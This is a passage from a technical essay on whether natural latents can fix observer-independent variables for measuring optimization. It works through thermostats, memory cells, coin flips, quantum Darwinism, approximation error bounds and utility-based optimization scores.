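The choice between these divisions affects the verdict. With the dial at 22°C, the temperature goes from two possible values to one, so the score is log₂(2/1) = 1 bit of optimization. If the setpoint is the only variable, the room starts with two possible states and ends with the same two, so the score is log₂(2/2) = 0 bits. The setpoint may be a good candidate for the thermostat's goal, but a description with only the setpoint omits the temperature, which the thermostat controls.

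The same problem arises whenever a system brings a variable to the same value from many starting points, because this destroys the information about where the variable started. Flint's definition requires such convergence to a target. A latent between two moments contains only the information that the system preserves from one to the other. So when the parts are moments in time, the rule that removes the idle bits must remove the starting value of the controlled variable, just as it would remove the square-root program's initial estimate.

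Dividing the room in space does better. The temperature is the same in both halves, while the idle bits sit in one memory chip in one half, so they are not redundant. But the square-root program also keeps its estimate in one place in memory, so a spatial division discards the estimate along with the idle bits, unless the program displays its progress on several screens. And if a machine copied the ten idle bits to both sides of the room before clearing them, the bits would enter the latent. That may be the right answer, since observers in different places could then have read them. Even so, the spatial division separates the thermostat from the idle bits by how widely each variable happens to be copied, not by whether it is under control or a pointless addition.

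The latent also depends on the time between the two moments. Suppose the gap between the air temperature and the setpoint halves every ten minutes, and draughts shift the temperature at random by about a tenth of a degree. With the dial at 22°C, a room that began at 30°C is at about 26°C after ten minutes, and one that began at 10°C is at about 16°C. The later temperature still depends clearly on the starting temperature, so the latent includes both the starting temperature and the setpoint. After two hours the two rooms differ by about five thousandths of a degree, far less than the random shifts from draughts, so the latent includes only the setpoint. Over several years people turn the dial, and the latent no longer includes even the original setpoint.

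Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case, in which some features of a system last through a period the observer chooses while the others become thoroughly scrambled. The lasting features are then an approximate natural latent between the start and the end of that period.

### Ways to choose the parts

Chan, Lang and Jenner raised the general difficulty in *Natural Abstractions*, two years before Wentworth and Lorell's paper. They imagine two particles that are always both on the positive side of a line or both on the negative side. Each particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But physicists also describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and the redundancy can vanish in those terms.

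Suppose both particles lie near +5 or both lie near −5, each with independent random scatter that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Either position then reveals the side with less than a one-in-a-million chance of error, so the side is very nearly a natural latent. The centre of mass also reveals the side, but the difference between the positions depends only on the scatter. Because the bell curves have equal width, this difference is exactly independent of the centre of mass. The two variables therefore share no information, and the latent over them is a constant.

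The usual defence is that physics is local, so patches of space and time are a natural way to divide the world. An observer may describe each patch in any way, and renaming its states won't change the latent. A centre of mass mixes the states of two separate patches, so it doesn't qualify as a part. Real observers also have little choice about how to divide the world, since their eyes and instruments are in particular places and take in one patch after another.

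Locality is a good reason to reject the centre of mass, and the rule isn't circular because locality doesn't refer to optimization. But it doesn't settle how to group the four cells, since the rows and columns of the square are both made of neighbouring cells. In the heated room, both divisions are also consistent with locality in space and time. An observer can use locality to choose which small patches to start from, but not to decide how to group them.

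We could require a summary to appear under every reasonable grouping. The temperature of a settled gas passes this test, because the latent is the same whether we divide the box into top and bottom, left and right, or a hundred cubes. The four cells fail because the columns share nothing. The test works well for gases, but in the heated room it works only for a single moment. It would rule out the starting temperature if we allowed a division into start and end.

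Another possibility is to list the natural latent for every grouping instead of choosing one grouping. Four cells can be divided into two or more parts in 14 ways. Two of these groupings give both bits, four give a single bit, one gives a constant and seven have no natural latent. The list is observer-independent, because everyone who starts with the same cells and makes the same predictions will write the same one. Each entry is relative to a grouping, as a velocity is relative to a reference frame, but it isn't arbitrary. However, ten cells already have 115,974 such groupings, and anyone judging the thermostat must still pick an entry.

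Moving objects create a further difficulty. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, part of a research agenda on building world models automatically, treats it as an unsolved problem how to choose which variables to compare, when to sample them and which functions of them to consider. One example is the glider in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. The glider is a small pattern that moves diagonally across the grid and regains its shape every four steps. An observer who watches a fixed set of cells sees it only briefly, so finding its lasting shape requires looking at different cells at different times. People who study fluids face a similar choice between watching a fixed point in a stream and following a particle as it drifts.

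The agenda is circular in that discovering the structure requires the right samples, but collecting those samples requires knowing which structure to follow. This is a serious problem for judging whether something is an optimizer, because an optimizer may move, as a mouse does when looking for cheese. If the parts are fixed regions of the floor, the mouse passes from one part to another. Parts could instead move with the mouse, but defining them that way requires having already decided that the mouse is a thing worth following.

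### The same gap in quantum physics

Physicists have met this problem in quantum Darwinism, a theory that also uses redundant records to explain why observers agree. It aims to explain why everyday objects have definite properties that anyone can check. In quantum mechanics, measuring an unknown state usually disturbs it, so a second observer may not find what the first one did. But people usually observe an object indirectly, by catching a small fraction of the light that has bounced off it, and the rest of the light carries the same information to others. *Objective properties from subjective quantum states* bases its notion of objectivity on this redundancy, which lets many observers learn an object's state without disturbing it.

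Only certain states, called pointer states, survive contact with the surroundings and leave such records. *Emergence of the Classical from within the Quantum Universe* (2021) measures objectivity by the number of separate fragments of the environment from which someone could learn the pointer state. If a thousandth of the scattered light is enough to learn it, there are about a thousand records. The fragments correspond to the parts over which one looks for a natural latent, and the pointer state to the information that each part reveals.

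The theory needs somebody to say what the systems and fragments are. Zurek's *Quantum Theory of the Classical* (2018) assumes a rule for combining the states of component systems, which presupposes that there are components. In an earlier survey, *Decoherence, Einselection, and the Existential Interpretation (the Rough Guide)*, Zurek had admitted that the question of what the systems are was "looming big" over the whole programme. The survey also considers replacing systems with coarse descriptions, but concludes that this would make things worse because such descriptions are entirely up to the observer.

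Fields (2010), in *Classical system boundaries cannot be determined within quantum Darwinism*, bases an objection on this admission. Fields takes a definition of objectivity from the theory's founders, under which a property is objective only if many observers can discover it with no prior knowledge of the system and no prior agreement about it. But each observer sees only one fragment of the environment. Two observers with matching records can't tell whether the records concern one object or two similar ones unless they have already agreed on where the object ends.

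In Fields's example, observers know that the object consists of a certain number of gold atoms and that the environment is visible light. They still can't work out which records to expect, because a gold vapour scatters light differently from a solid block. Physicists who calculate such records for a grain of dust start by assuming a grain with a position and electrical properties, and so a boundary. Fields's standard is severe, since under it the observers can't even point at the object. But a milder form of the objection applies to natural latents, because Alice and Bob can agree without shared concepts only after they have agreed about the parts.

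Physicists have responded in different ways. *Decoherence, measurement and interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2009) accepts the dependence and holds that the process by which quantum behaviour disappears is relative to the quantities one chooses to observe. On this view, the problem is less serious than Zurek feared. This position is close to Abel and colleagues' view of agency, except that physicists can calculate exactly what follows from each choice.

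*Quantum Mereology* (2020) tries to derive the parts instead. It starts with only the space of possible states, the law by which they change and an initial state, and looks for the most useful way to split the whole into subsystems, meaning one in which their behavior is nearly classical. For example, a four-dimensional space of states might describe two particles with two states each, but nothing in the space itself identifies the particles. A similar rule for natural latents would choose the parts by how the system behaves, regardless of whether it optimizes, but "useful" and "nearly classical" would need definitions that everyone could apply consistently.

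Riedel (2016), in *Classical Branch Structure from Spatial Redundancy in a Many-Body Wavefunction*, assumes less than Zurek and proves more about uniqueness. Riedel assumes only a division of the world into microscopic sites in space, and asks whether the quantities with redundant records are all compatible, meaning that the world splits into alternatives in each of which they all have definite values. Redundancy alone does not ensure this. For example, two particles can be prepared so that their spins match along both a vertical and a horizontal axis. Each particle then holds a record of both quantities, but the two quantities can't have definite values together. The Shor code, a method of protecting quantum information from errors, produces the same conflict with arbitrarily many records of each quantity.

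In the Shor code, every record of one quantity overlaps every record of the other, so the records have to be long and delicate. Riedel proves that two quantities can conflict only if some pair of records of one overlaps all the records of the other. We can therefore get a single preferred description by fixing a length and counting only quantities with records in at least three regions, where each region fits inside a sphere with that length as its radius and is at least that length from the others. All such quantities are compatible, and together they give the description. The guarantee fails if each quantity has only two records.

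The result concerns a single moment, so it corresponds to dividing the heated room in space. A similar rule for classical systems would keep the temperature of the air, which many small regions record, and drop ten idle bits in one chip. But Riedel acknowledges that nothing in the theory explains the choice of length scale. One suggestion is the size of a human brain, about 20 centimetres. At that scale a room has a temperature, but information recorded only in different parts of a bacterium's body doesn't count. At a scale of a tenth of a micrometre it could count. Somebody has to choose the scale before the rule can be used to identify the variables that describe the bacterium.

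## Whether small approximation errors can change the verdict

Even when observers agree on the parts, they rarely find a variable that meets both conditions exactly. A rule for selecting the variables used to judge optimization must therefore allow some error, and the amount allowed may determine whether a system counts as an optimizer.

### How the errors add up

Wentworth and Lorell measure both errors in bits. The mediation error is the KL divergence of the true distribution from one in which the parts are independent given the latent. With two parts, this equals the mutual information between them given the latent. The redundancy error is the conditional entropy of the latent given a single part. If this differs between the parts, they use the larger value.

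In the exact case, a mediator M determines any redundant variable R. In the approximate case, it nearly does:

H(R | M) ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

The left side is the uncertainty about R that remains once M is known. Also learning the first part would reduce this uncertainty to at most one redundancy error, because the first part nearly determines R. The reduction equals the information that the first part adds about R when M is already known. Given M, the first part adds at most the mediation error in information about the second part. Once the second part is known too, the first part adds at most another redundancy error in information about R. Adding the three errors gives the bound.

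The probability that the best guess about a variable is wrong is at most half the variable's conditional entropy in bits. For a yes-or-no question, an even chance of error corresponds to 1 bit and no chance of error to 0 bits. Between those points the entropy curve lies above a straight line, so a 10 per cent chance of error corresponds to 0.47 bits rather than 0.2. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether low conditional entropy implies that some function gives the right value with high probability, and this inequality shows that it does.

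### Two thousand flips

Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and computes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them with no error.

The redundant variable is the median of the first batch. The first batch determines it exactly, and the second nearly does, since the two medians will almost certainly match unless the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt for only about 6 per cent of possible biases. In those cases the uncertainty is about 1 bit, which suggests an average of about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

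The bound is therefore 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Someone who guessed Carol's first median from the coin's bias would be wrong at most about 6 per cent of the time.

The first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors is needed. This halves the bound to 0.058 bits and the disagreement rate to 2.9 per cent. Calculating the uncertainty directly gives still lower figures, about 0.041 bits and 1.3 per cent. Making both batches four times as long would roughly halve all these figures.

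### Many small parts

The bound would be useless if every flip were a separate part. Suppose R is whether the coin favours heads. A single flip that lands heads raises the probability that it does from 1/2 to 3/4, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Twice that is 1.62 bits, more than the 1 bit that R contains.

One could relax the redundancy condition to require only that any 999 of 1,000 flips determine the bias. Wentworth and Lorell point out that their error bound then grows with the number of parts, so they divide such data into two batches. Grouping can't increase the mediation error or the redundancy error, because dependence between flips in the same batch no longer counts against mediation, and a batch reveals at least as much about the bias as any flip in it.

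Grouping the parts has two drawbacks, however. First, a summary that an observer can recover from either half of the data is less widely available than one that appears in every small piece. Second, an observer who groups the parts to reduce the error is using the same freedom that made the latent depend on the observer in the square of four memory cells, where the choice between rows and columns determined whether the latent held 2 bits or none.

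There is also a tradeoff between the two errors when the parts are fixed. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* shows that, among the best available summaries, more detailed ones have a smaller mediation error but a larger redundancy error, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give each.

Suppose an informant names the colour of a card. The two obvious summaries of the card and the informant's answer are a constant and a copy of the card's colour. If the informant is wrong one time in four, the constant is better, because its mediation error is 0.19 bits and the copy's redundancy error is 0.81 bits. If the informant is wrong one time in a hundred, those errors are 0.92 and 0.08 bits, so the copy is better. The preference switches when the informant is wrong about 11 per cent of the time, or about 6 per cent if redundancy errors count double, as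 in the bound. Someone who always arranges for a red card performs 1 bit of optimization if the colour is a variable and none if it isn't. When the informant's error rate is between 6 and 11 per cent, whether that person counts as optimizing therefore depends on how the two errors are weighted.

### A rare flag

A summary can have a tiny error and still leave out the one variable an optimizer controls. In an example that Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss, two computers are connected only by a shared flag, which is set on both or on neither. Under ordinary conditions, it is set one time in a million.

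The exact natural latent is the flag. Suppose an observer who tolerates small errors uses a constant instead, and so leaves the flag out. The constant has no redundancy error. Its mediation error is the information that the two copies share, which is the entropy of the flag:

0.000001 × log₂(1,000,000) + 0.999999 × log₂(1/0.999999) ≈ 0.00002 bits

This is less than 1/2000 of the redundancy error in Carol's example. Suppose some process always sets the flag. By Yudkowsky's measure, it performs about 19.9 bits of optimization, but the observer who left out the flag counts none.

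The bound still holds in this case. Someone who knows only the constant and guesses that the flag isn't set is wrong one time in a million. After the process takes over, the same guess is wrong every time. As the flag gets rarer, the error shrinks towards zero while the optimization grows. If the flag is set one time in 2⁵⁰, the error is about 0.00000000000005 bits and the process performs 50 bits of optimization. So no fixed tolerance above zero prevents the problem.

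A stricter tolerance would keep this flag, but noise can exclude it even when the observer picks the summary with the smaller total error. If the second computer records the wrong value one time in a hundred, leaving out the flag causes a mediation error of about 6 millionths of a bit, while including the first computer's copy causes a redundancy error of about 15 millionths.

The coin example has the same weakness. Suppose a mint makes its coins so fair that every bias lies between 0.499 and 0.501. This range had a probability of 0.002 beforehand, so the mint performs about 9 bits of optimization. But Carol's two medians now disagree about half the time, and the uncertainty about the first median rises from 0.041 bits to almost 1 bit. The medians are still heads half the time, as they were before, so someone who recorded only medians would count no optimization.

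Under Yudkowsky's measure, optimization means bringing about states that would otherwise be rare. An error averaged over ordinary conditions gives little weight to those states, so a small average error is weak evidence that a summary will serve for judging an optimizer.

### Testing the summary where the optimizer acts

Measuring the error under the distribution that the optimizer produces makes the problem worse, if taken literally. Once the flag is always set, it has no entropy, so the computers share no uncertainty and the constant has no error. The flag drops out of the latent because the process controls it completely, just as the starting temperature dropped out when the thermostat erased it.

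A better version keeps the summary chosen under ordinary conditions and measures how badly it predicts the new ones. An observer who left out the flag treats the two copies as independent and gives a probability of one in a trillion that both are set, which is 39.9 bits of surprise. An observer who included the flag gives the same event a probability of one in a million, or 19.9 bits. Leaving out the flag adds 20 bits of surprise when the optimizer is at work, compared with an average of 0.00002 bits when it is not.

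This version catches the mistake, but the observer must know what the optimizer does. Two observers who suspect different targets will test different states and may keep different variables. The choice of variables would then depend on which target the observer suspects, so the description would no longer be privileged.

Mixing ordinary and optimized conditions has a similar drawback, because somebody has to list the distributions that go into the mixture. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* proves that if a latent remains natural when the proportions of a mixture change, it is natural under each distribution in the mixture. If we mix the ordinary computers equally with ones whose flag is always set, the flag is set about half the time, and leaving it out of the latent adds an error of 1 bit. A latent that works for every proportion must therefore include the flag.

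Instead of guessing the target, observers could guard against every optimizer up to a certain strength. Suppose a k-bit optimizer confines a system to states whose total ordinary probability is 2⁻ᵏ, without changing their relative odds. It can then raise a disagreement rate by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. To keep disagreement below 1 per cent against any such 20-bit optimizer, the ordinary rate must be below about one in a hundred million. With the 6 per cent bound in Carol's example, an optimizer of just over 4 bits could raise disagreement to 100 per cent.

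This rule doesn't specify a target, so it is much closer to observer-independent, though observers must still agree on k. If k can be arbitrarily large, they must keep every fact that the parts share, however rare, and the summary may no longer be small.

Temperature passes this test easily in a gas at equilibrium. The chance that two cubic millimetres of ordinary air differ by 1 per cent or more in temperature is less than one in 2 to the power of a trillion. But a heater at one end of a room produces such a difference. Whether the heater counts as an extremely strong optimizer or as part of ordinary conditions depends on the distribution the observer started with.

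### Observers who nearly agree

The bound allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it still assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the parts. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows by counterexample that nearly identical predictions are not enough.

A million random bits enter a channel and a million come out. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and gives probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to a fault that makes the output unrelated random bits. Bob is almost certain of the fault, and gives probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel working. For Alice, the whole message is a natural latent between input and output, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a constant is a natural latent, with an equally small error. The KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, but their latents differ by a million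 bits. A longer message would increase the difference between the latents without changing the divergence.

Several readers doubted that this was a defect, because fifty bits of evidence is a lot and a single decisive experiment can rightly make scientists replace their concepts. Another reader suggested that a realistic observer would keep a separate summary for each hypothesis and weigh them, as people do with rival theories. These are reasonable defences of natural latents as an account of concepts. They help less with optimization, because a verdict compares the world with the optimizer to the world without it, and those two may differ as much as Alice's and Bob's. If an engineer repairs Bob's channel, Bob's constant leaves out the variable that shows the repair.

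A partial repair is to construct a latent by redrawing each part at random given the others. In this example, Alice's and Bob's redrawn latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but the information each value gives them about the channel differs by only about 100 bits. The same document proves a general bound of this kind, which weakens as the number of variables grows. So the original claim about approximate agreement is false, and the known replacement is weaker.

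### Latents that contain noise

Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition applies to what they call deterministic latents, which each part nearly determines. An earlier version of the theory used a looser condition, which allows stochastic latents. Neither part has to determine a stochastic latent, but once either part is known, the other must add almost nothing about it. For example, one could append a private coin toss to the 100-bit key that the thousand computers share. Any one computer reveals the key and none reveals the toss, so a second computer adds nothing, and the enlarged latent meets the looser condition. Stochastic latents can therefore carry any amount of irrelevant noise, which weakens the claim that different observers' latents match.

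Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error. This is easy to show in the exact case. In August 2025 they published a proof for the approximate case, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, in which the error grew by a factor of about nine.

The proof relied on an earlier theorem, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Resampling replaces the latent with a new one drawn at random using only one of the parts. The new latent meets one redundancy condition perfectly, because the other part adds no further information about it. The theorem was supposed to show that the error in the other redundancy condition stayed small.

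In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report that they spent about 20 hours working through the proof, hoping to improve it, and instead found a fatal flaw. One step used an approximation that is accurate only when two probabilities are close in proportion to their size. Two tiny probabilities can differ by a tiny amount even if one is many times the other. Harwood and Gillen found cases in which the error grew more than tenfold and, with Lorell's help, others in which the growth had no limit. In one family of cases, some outcomes had probabilities of around 10⁻⁹⁰. The theorem failed for much the same reason as the summary without the flag, because an average can hide large proportional differences in rare states.

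Later results support the conjecture itself. In Harwood and Gillen's numerical search for the worst case, the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. In August 2026 Lorell, working with language models, proved that for two parts with finitely many states, the best deterministic latent's error is always within a constant factor of the best stochastic one's. The computer-checked proof gave a factor of 1,771. Others soon reduced it to 698 and then to 96, and showed that it can't be lower than 1.948. They also proved versions for more than two parts, with factors that depend on the number of parts.

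The factor's size matters in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, a factor of 1,771 guarantees only that some deterministic latent has an error below 1.77 bits, and a latent with that much error could be useless. A factor of 96 lowers the bound to 0.096 bits, so the latent's value could be correctly inferred from either part at least 95 per cent of the time.

A stronger form of the conjecture is false. That form requires the deterministic latent to match the stochastic latent's mediation error exactly and keep redundancy error within a constant factor of the stochastic latent's. But a stochastic latent can include a shared but noisy fact one time in a hundred and omit it otherwise, which slightly reduces mediation error while adding very little redundancy error. A deterministic latent can't do this, so matching that mediation error requires a hundred times the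 redundancy error.

None of this affects the bound in Carol's example. Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper assumes deterministic latents and doesn't use resampling, so its approximate uniqueness and translation theorems still hold for observers who make the same predictions. The 2026 proof makes those theorems apply more widely, because it shows that if there is a good enough stochastic latent between two parts, there is also a deterministic one. It doesn't help with rare states, since its errors are still averages over ordinary conditions.

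### Whether KL divergence is the right measure

Lorell tried a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, because the resampling theorem had failed. This measure is the average of two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. It is the same in either order, and its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so going through a third distribution is never shorter than going directly. KL divergence has neither property. In October 2025 Lorell proved, in a result that still stands, that under the new measure resampling never raises an error above five times the sum of the original errors.

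However, the new measure is less sensitive to rare states. It gives an error of about 0.0000015 bits for leaving out the flag, roughly a fourteenth of the KL figure. It also can't exceed 1 bit, so it could not reflect the 20-bit error that results from leaving out the flag once the process has set it. A measure that makes the theorems easier to prove may therefore be worse for judging optimizers.

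*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers whether its counterexample counts against using KL divergence to measure error, since Alice's and Bob's predictions are intuitively very different. But it gives reasons to keep KL divergence, which fits well with the rest of information theory and with thermodynamics, where the researchers hope to apply their results. The proofs of the bound also depend on how KL errors add up.

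One reader of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* proposed comparing summaries by what happens when somebody intervenes in the world. Two sets of predictions would then be close if they led to similar actions. The flag would matter if setting it changed someone's plans, even if it was rarely set otherwise. But the actions a summary leads to depend on what the person wants, so this measure would make the choice of variables depend on the observer's goals again.

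## What a verdict needs besides variables

Two observers who agree on the variables can still reach different verdicts. Suppose someone shakes Wentworth's marble into one of the four lower slots of its 16-slot box. That could count as 2 bits of optimization, 1 bit or none, depending on what would have happened otherwise. The observers may also need to agree on which slots count as good, how long to wait before looking, and what interference the result must withstand.

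### What would have happened anyway

The marble scored 2 bits because all 16 slots were equally likely beforehand. If the box had already leaned so that half the probability was spread evenly over the lower four slots, the probability of each of those slots would rise only from 1/8 to 1/4, and the score would be 1 bit. If the marble always settled evenly among those four slots anyway, the score would be zero.

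Wentworth's theorem that bits of optimization fade with distance holds for any reference distribution, so it can't help anyone choose one. One reader applied it to an online game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs a second. In an hour a player supplies 36 million bits, so the player can't ensure any outcome whose chance was below 1 in 2^36,000,000. Wentworth agreed with this reading. Another reader objected that it compares the player with someone who presses keys at random. If the comparison is instead with a player who has walked away, any keystroke had zero probability, the divergence is infinite, and the theorem sets no limit. A third reader suggested comparing the player with an "instinctual" one who isn't trying to achieve anything, but didn't know how to define such a player. Someone else thought, and Wentworth agreed, that the origin of the reference distribution was outside the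 scope of Wentworth's work and was much the same question as where the probabilities in statistical mechanics come from.

Sometimes an experiment can supply the reference. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one participant described a robot that tidies a room. If the room would be tidy only one time in 2,048 without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits. An experimenter can avoid relying on an imagined world by setting up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without.

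This works only if the observer knows what to remove. In Yudkowsky's example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can predict that the car will reach the airport, but not which turns it will take. To score the friend, the visitor compares this result with where a driver who turned at random would end up. A critic pointed out that the visitor never expected the friend to drive randomly. To construct that baseline, the visitor has to ignore the driver's goal while still using everything else the visitor knows about the city. An algorithm for doing this would probably have to detect the agent first, so the measure is better for checking a suspected optimizer than for finding one.

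Another participant in the same discussion argued that any measure without an explicit reference contains an implicit one, "while pretending it is 'objective'". The participant imagined a list of outcomes headed by "the laws of physics hold", followed by an enormous number of ways they might break. With a million such ways, simply counting outcomes gives any ordinary event about 19.9 bits for keeping the laws intact.

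One reader of Wentworth's theorem favoured always using a uniform reference, partly because KL divergence increases with displacement as well as narrowing. If a bell curve moves ten standard deviations without changing shape, the divergence is 72 bits, although the outcomes are as spread out as before. But a uniform distribution depends on how an observer labels the states. Suppose a brake keeps a gear within the lower half of its possible speeds. An observer who treats all speeds as equally likely counts 1 bit. A second observer records the gear's energy, which is proportional to the square of its speed, and treats all energies as equally likely. The lower half of the speeds is the lowest quarter of the energies, so this observer counts 2 bits. Speed and energy determine each other exactly, so they count as the same description, yet the verdicts differ. The observers would agree if they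 carried the same probabilities over from one label to the other.

### What counts as doing well

If someone always puts the marble in the leftmost lower slot, the marble's distribution diverges from uniform by 4 bits. Yudkowsky's measure also gives 4 bits if that slot is the best of the 16. It gives 2 bits if all four lower slots are equally good and better than the rest, and zero if that slot is the worst.

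A ranking doesn't record how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, seeks a measure that uses utilities. Utilities have no natural unit or zero point, because multiplying them all by ten or adding 100 to each leaves every choice the same. Neither change should therefore affect a good measure.

Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, each with a default probability of 1/3, and someone achieves the best one. The candidates score this as follows.

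| Measure | Original score | Utilities × 10 | Utilities + 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default chance of doing as well, in bits (Yudkowsky) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Share of default utility, in bits | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Saving in description length, in bits (Wentworth) | 1.67 | 16.67 | 1.67 |
| Proportional gain in expected utility | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

The second measure takes each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome's, then calculates the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Here that share is 4/7, so the measure gives log₂(7/4), or about 0.81. The last measure adapts an early proposal by Alex Altair, who researches optimization.

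MacDermott and Oldenziel rejected the second measure because an outcome that never happens can change it. By their formula, adding an outcome with zero probability and a utility of −1,000 raises the score to 1.58 bits. The three real outcomes are then almost equally far above the worst, so the measure becomes nearly the same as Yudkowsky's. MacDermott and Oldenziel argue instead that such an addition can push the score towards zero, since nearly all the default utility then comes from avoiding an outcome that was never going to happen. Their reasoning fits a simpler measure, the logarithm of the ratio of achieved to default utility, with both measured from the worst outcome. The same addition lowers that score from 0.78 bits to 0.002, so both measures are fragile.

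Yudkowsky's measure avoids this fault but can give the worse of two actions a higher score. Making the middle outcome certain gives an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An even gamble between the worst and best outcomes gives an expected utility of 2 but averages 0.79 bits.

In a sequel, MacDermott and Oldenziel listed six requirements for a score: it should vary continuously, ignore the unit of utility, ignore its zero point, be zero when expected utility doesn't change, rise whenever expected utility rises, and score a random mixture of two actions at the average of their scores. They proved that any measure meeting all six is just expected utility with a chosen unit and zero point. The researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed a measure that drops the requirement about mixtures. It counts the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would have done as much good, so someone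 who always chooses the leftmost slot when any lower slot would do earns nothing for the extra precision. The disturbance is a KL divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions. In the order MacDermott and Oldenziel use, making a lower slot certain takes infinitely many bits, while in the reverse order it takes 2.

One reader questioned the premise that more utility means more optimization. Someone who wants money might earn more from a menial job than from robbing a person at gunpoint and escaping, but the robbery is harder to carry out. Another person replied that we may want to count only useful optimization. The two sides seem to be measuring different things, and describing the robbery won't settle which of them "optimization" should mean.

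### A bar, a bottle and a thermostat

A metal bar, a capped bottle of water and a thermostat all have familiar macroscopic variables, such as temperature and the position of the water, but verdicts about whether they optimize can still differ.

If one end of an insulated metal bar is hot and the other cold, its temperature evens out. A reader of *The ground of optimization* pointed out that this seems to satisfy Flint's definition. The basin contains every pattern of temperatures that doesn't vaporize the bar, the target contains only the uniform ones, and if someone heats the middle of the bar, the temperature evens out again. *Defining optimization* accepts that simple attractors like this are optimizers, and says the more interesting cases involve agents.

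The bar's score on Yudkowsky's measure depends on the reference distribution. Suppose we record its temperature at ten points, rounding each reading to one of 100 values, and rank uniform patterns above all others. If every pattern is equally likely, only 100 of the 100¹⁰ patterns are uniform, so the bar scores about 59.8 bits. If we weight each pattern by the number of molecular arrangements that produce it, almost all the weight falls on patterns that are very nearly uniform, so the score is close to zero, ignoring tiny fluctuations.

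Flint uses the second kind of weighting for the universe. Almost all of the universe's possible configurations are close to maximum entropy, so the target nearly fills the basin, and the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system. By the same reasoning, the insulated bar is not much of an optimizer. The reader who proposed the bar replied that if we count macroscopic states instead, the universe moves toward a tiny target and is an extremely powerful optimizer, though a very slow one.

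The capped bottle comes from Daniel Filan, who used it to show that some definitions of optimization are too broad. The cap keeps the water in a small region when it could otherwise go anywhere. Flint denies that the bottle is an optimizing system, because the water starts in the target set and stays there, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return. But the test that worked for the robot, removing the supposed optimizer, gives the cap a score too. Suppose an open bottle would still be full after an hour with probability 0.999, and after two months with probability 0.001. Then the cap scores 0.001 bits for keeping the bottle full for an hour and about 10 bits for two months.

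One reader thought Flint excluded too much by requiring the target set to be smaller than the basin. An AI might guard a chess position for as long as possible but not care about it once somebody had moved a piece. Its target set would be the same as its basin, as with the bottle. One answer is to include approaching disturbances in the starting state. The AI then keeps the position whether or not a cat is walking towards the board, so many starting states lead to the same protected position. The bottle cap also passes this test if the only disturbances are gentle knocks, but it fails if a hand is about to unscrew it.

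A thermostat set to 20°C brings the room back to that temperature after someone opens a window, so it passes Flint's test. But a metal bar hanging in air at 20°C also returns to 20°C after someone heats or cools it. To separate the two, we have to let the weather change. The thermostat still keeps the room at 20°C if its equipment is powerful enough, while a bar hanging outdoors takes on the temperature of the air. If we also let someone reverse the heater's wiring, the thermostat fails too.

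*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) makes this dependence explicit. It calls a pattern robust, relative to a target and a set of surroundings, only if the pattern reaches the target in all of those surroundings. An "eater", for example, absorbs gliders travelling towards it and ends up alone on the board. The essay originally counted the empty board as an optimizing system too, because small clumps of added cells die out. It dropped the example because any finite pattern is equally robust to such clumps in the empty space around it. Even if the clause about disturbances in Flint's definition is redundant, as the reviewer argued, someone still has to decide which disturbed states belong to the basin.

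### How long the result must last

The verdict also depends on how long we watch the system. After a few seconds the bar has barely begun to even out, and after five minutes the thermostat may not have warmed the room. If we wait long enough, no sealed system stays at its target, because its power source runs down, its materials decay, and eventually only a uniform gas remains. Flint concedes that in this sense there are no optimizing systems, but doesn't think this is a serious objection, since people describe heat regulators without mentioning the end of the universe. Flint suggests allowing an external power source, and also suggests judging whether a system tends towards its target up to a stated time T. *Defining optimization* also allows optimization to be temporary, since in many physical systems the possible states eventually spread out again.

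The system may also have to stay at its target. A swinging pendulum passes through its lowest point on every swing but stays there only after friction has stopped it. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* distinguishes between reaching a target at some step and remaining in it from some step onwards. The pendulum meets the first standard within one swing but may take many minutes to meet the second.

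### Many possible worlds

Vanessa Kosoy, the reviewer who identified Flint's targets with attractors, also objected that agency is optimization plus learning. An agent can steer any of a class of possible worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. Bacteria and a warming climate also tend towards certain outcomes, so a risk analysis that ignored learning would group AI with pandemics and runaway global warming, although these dangers need very different remedies.

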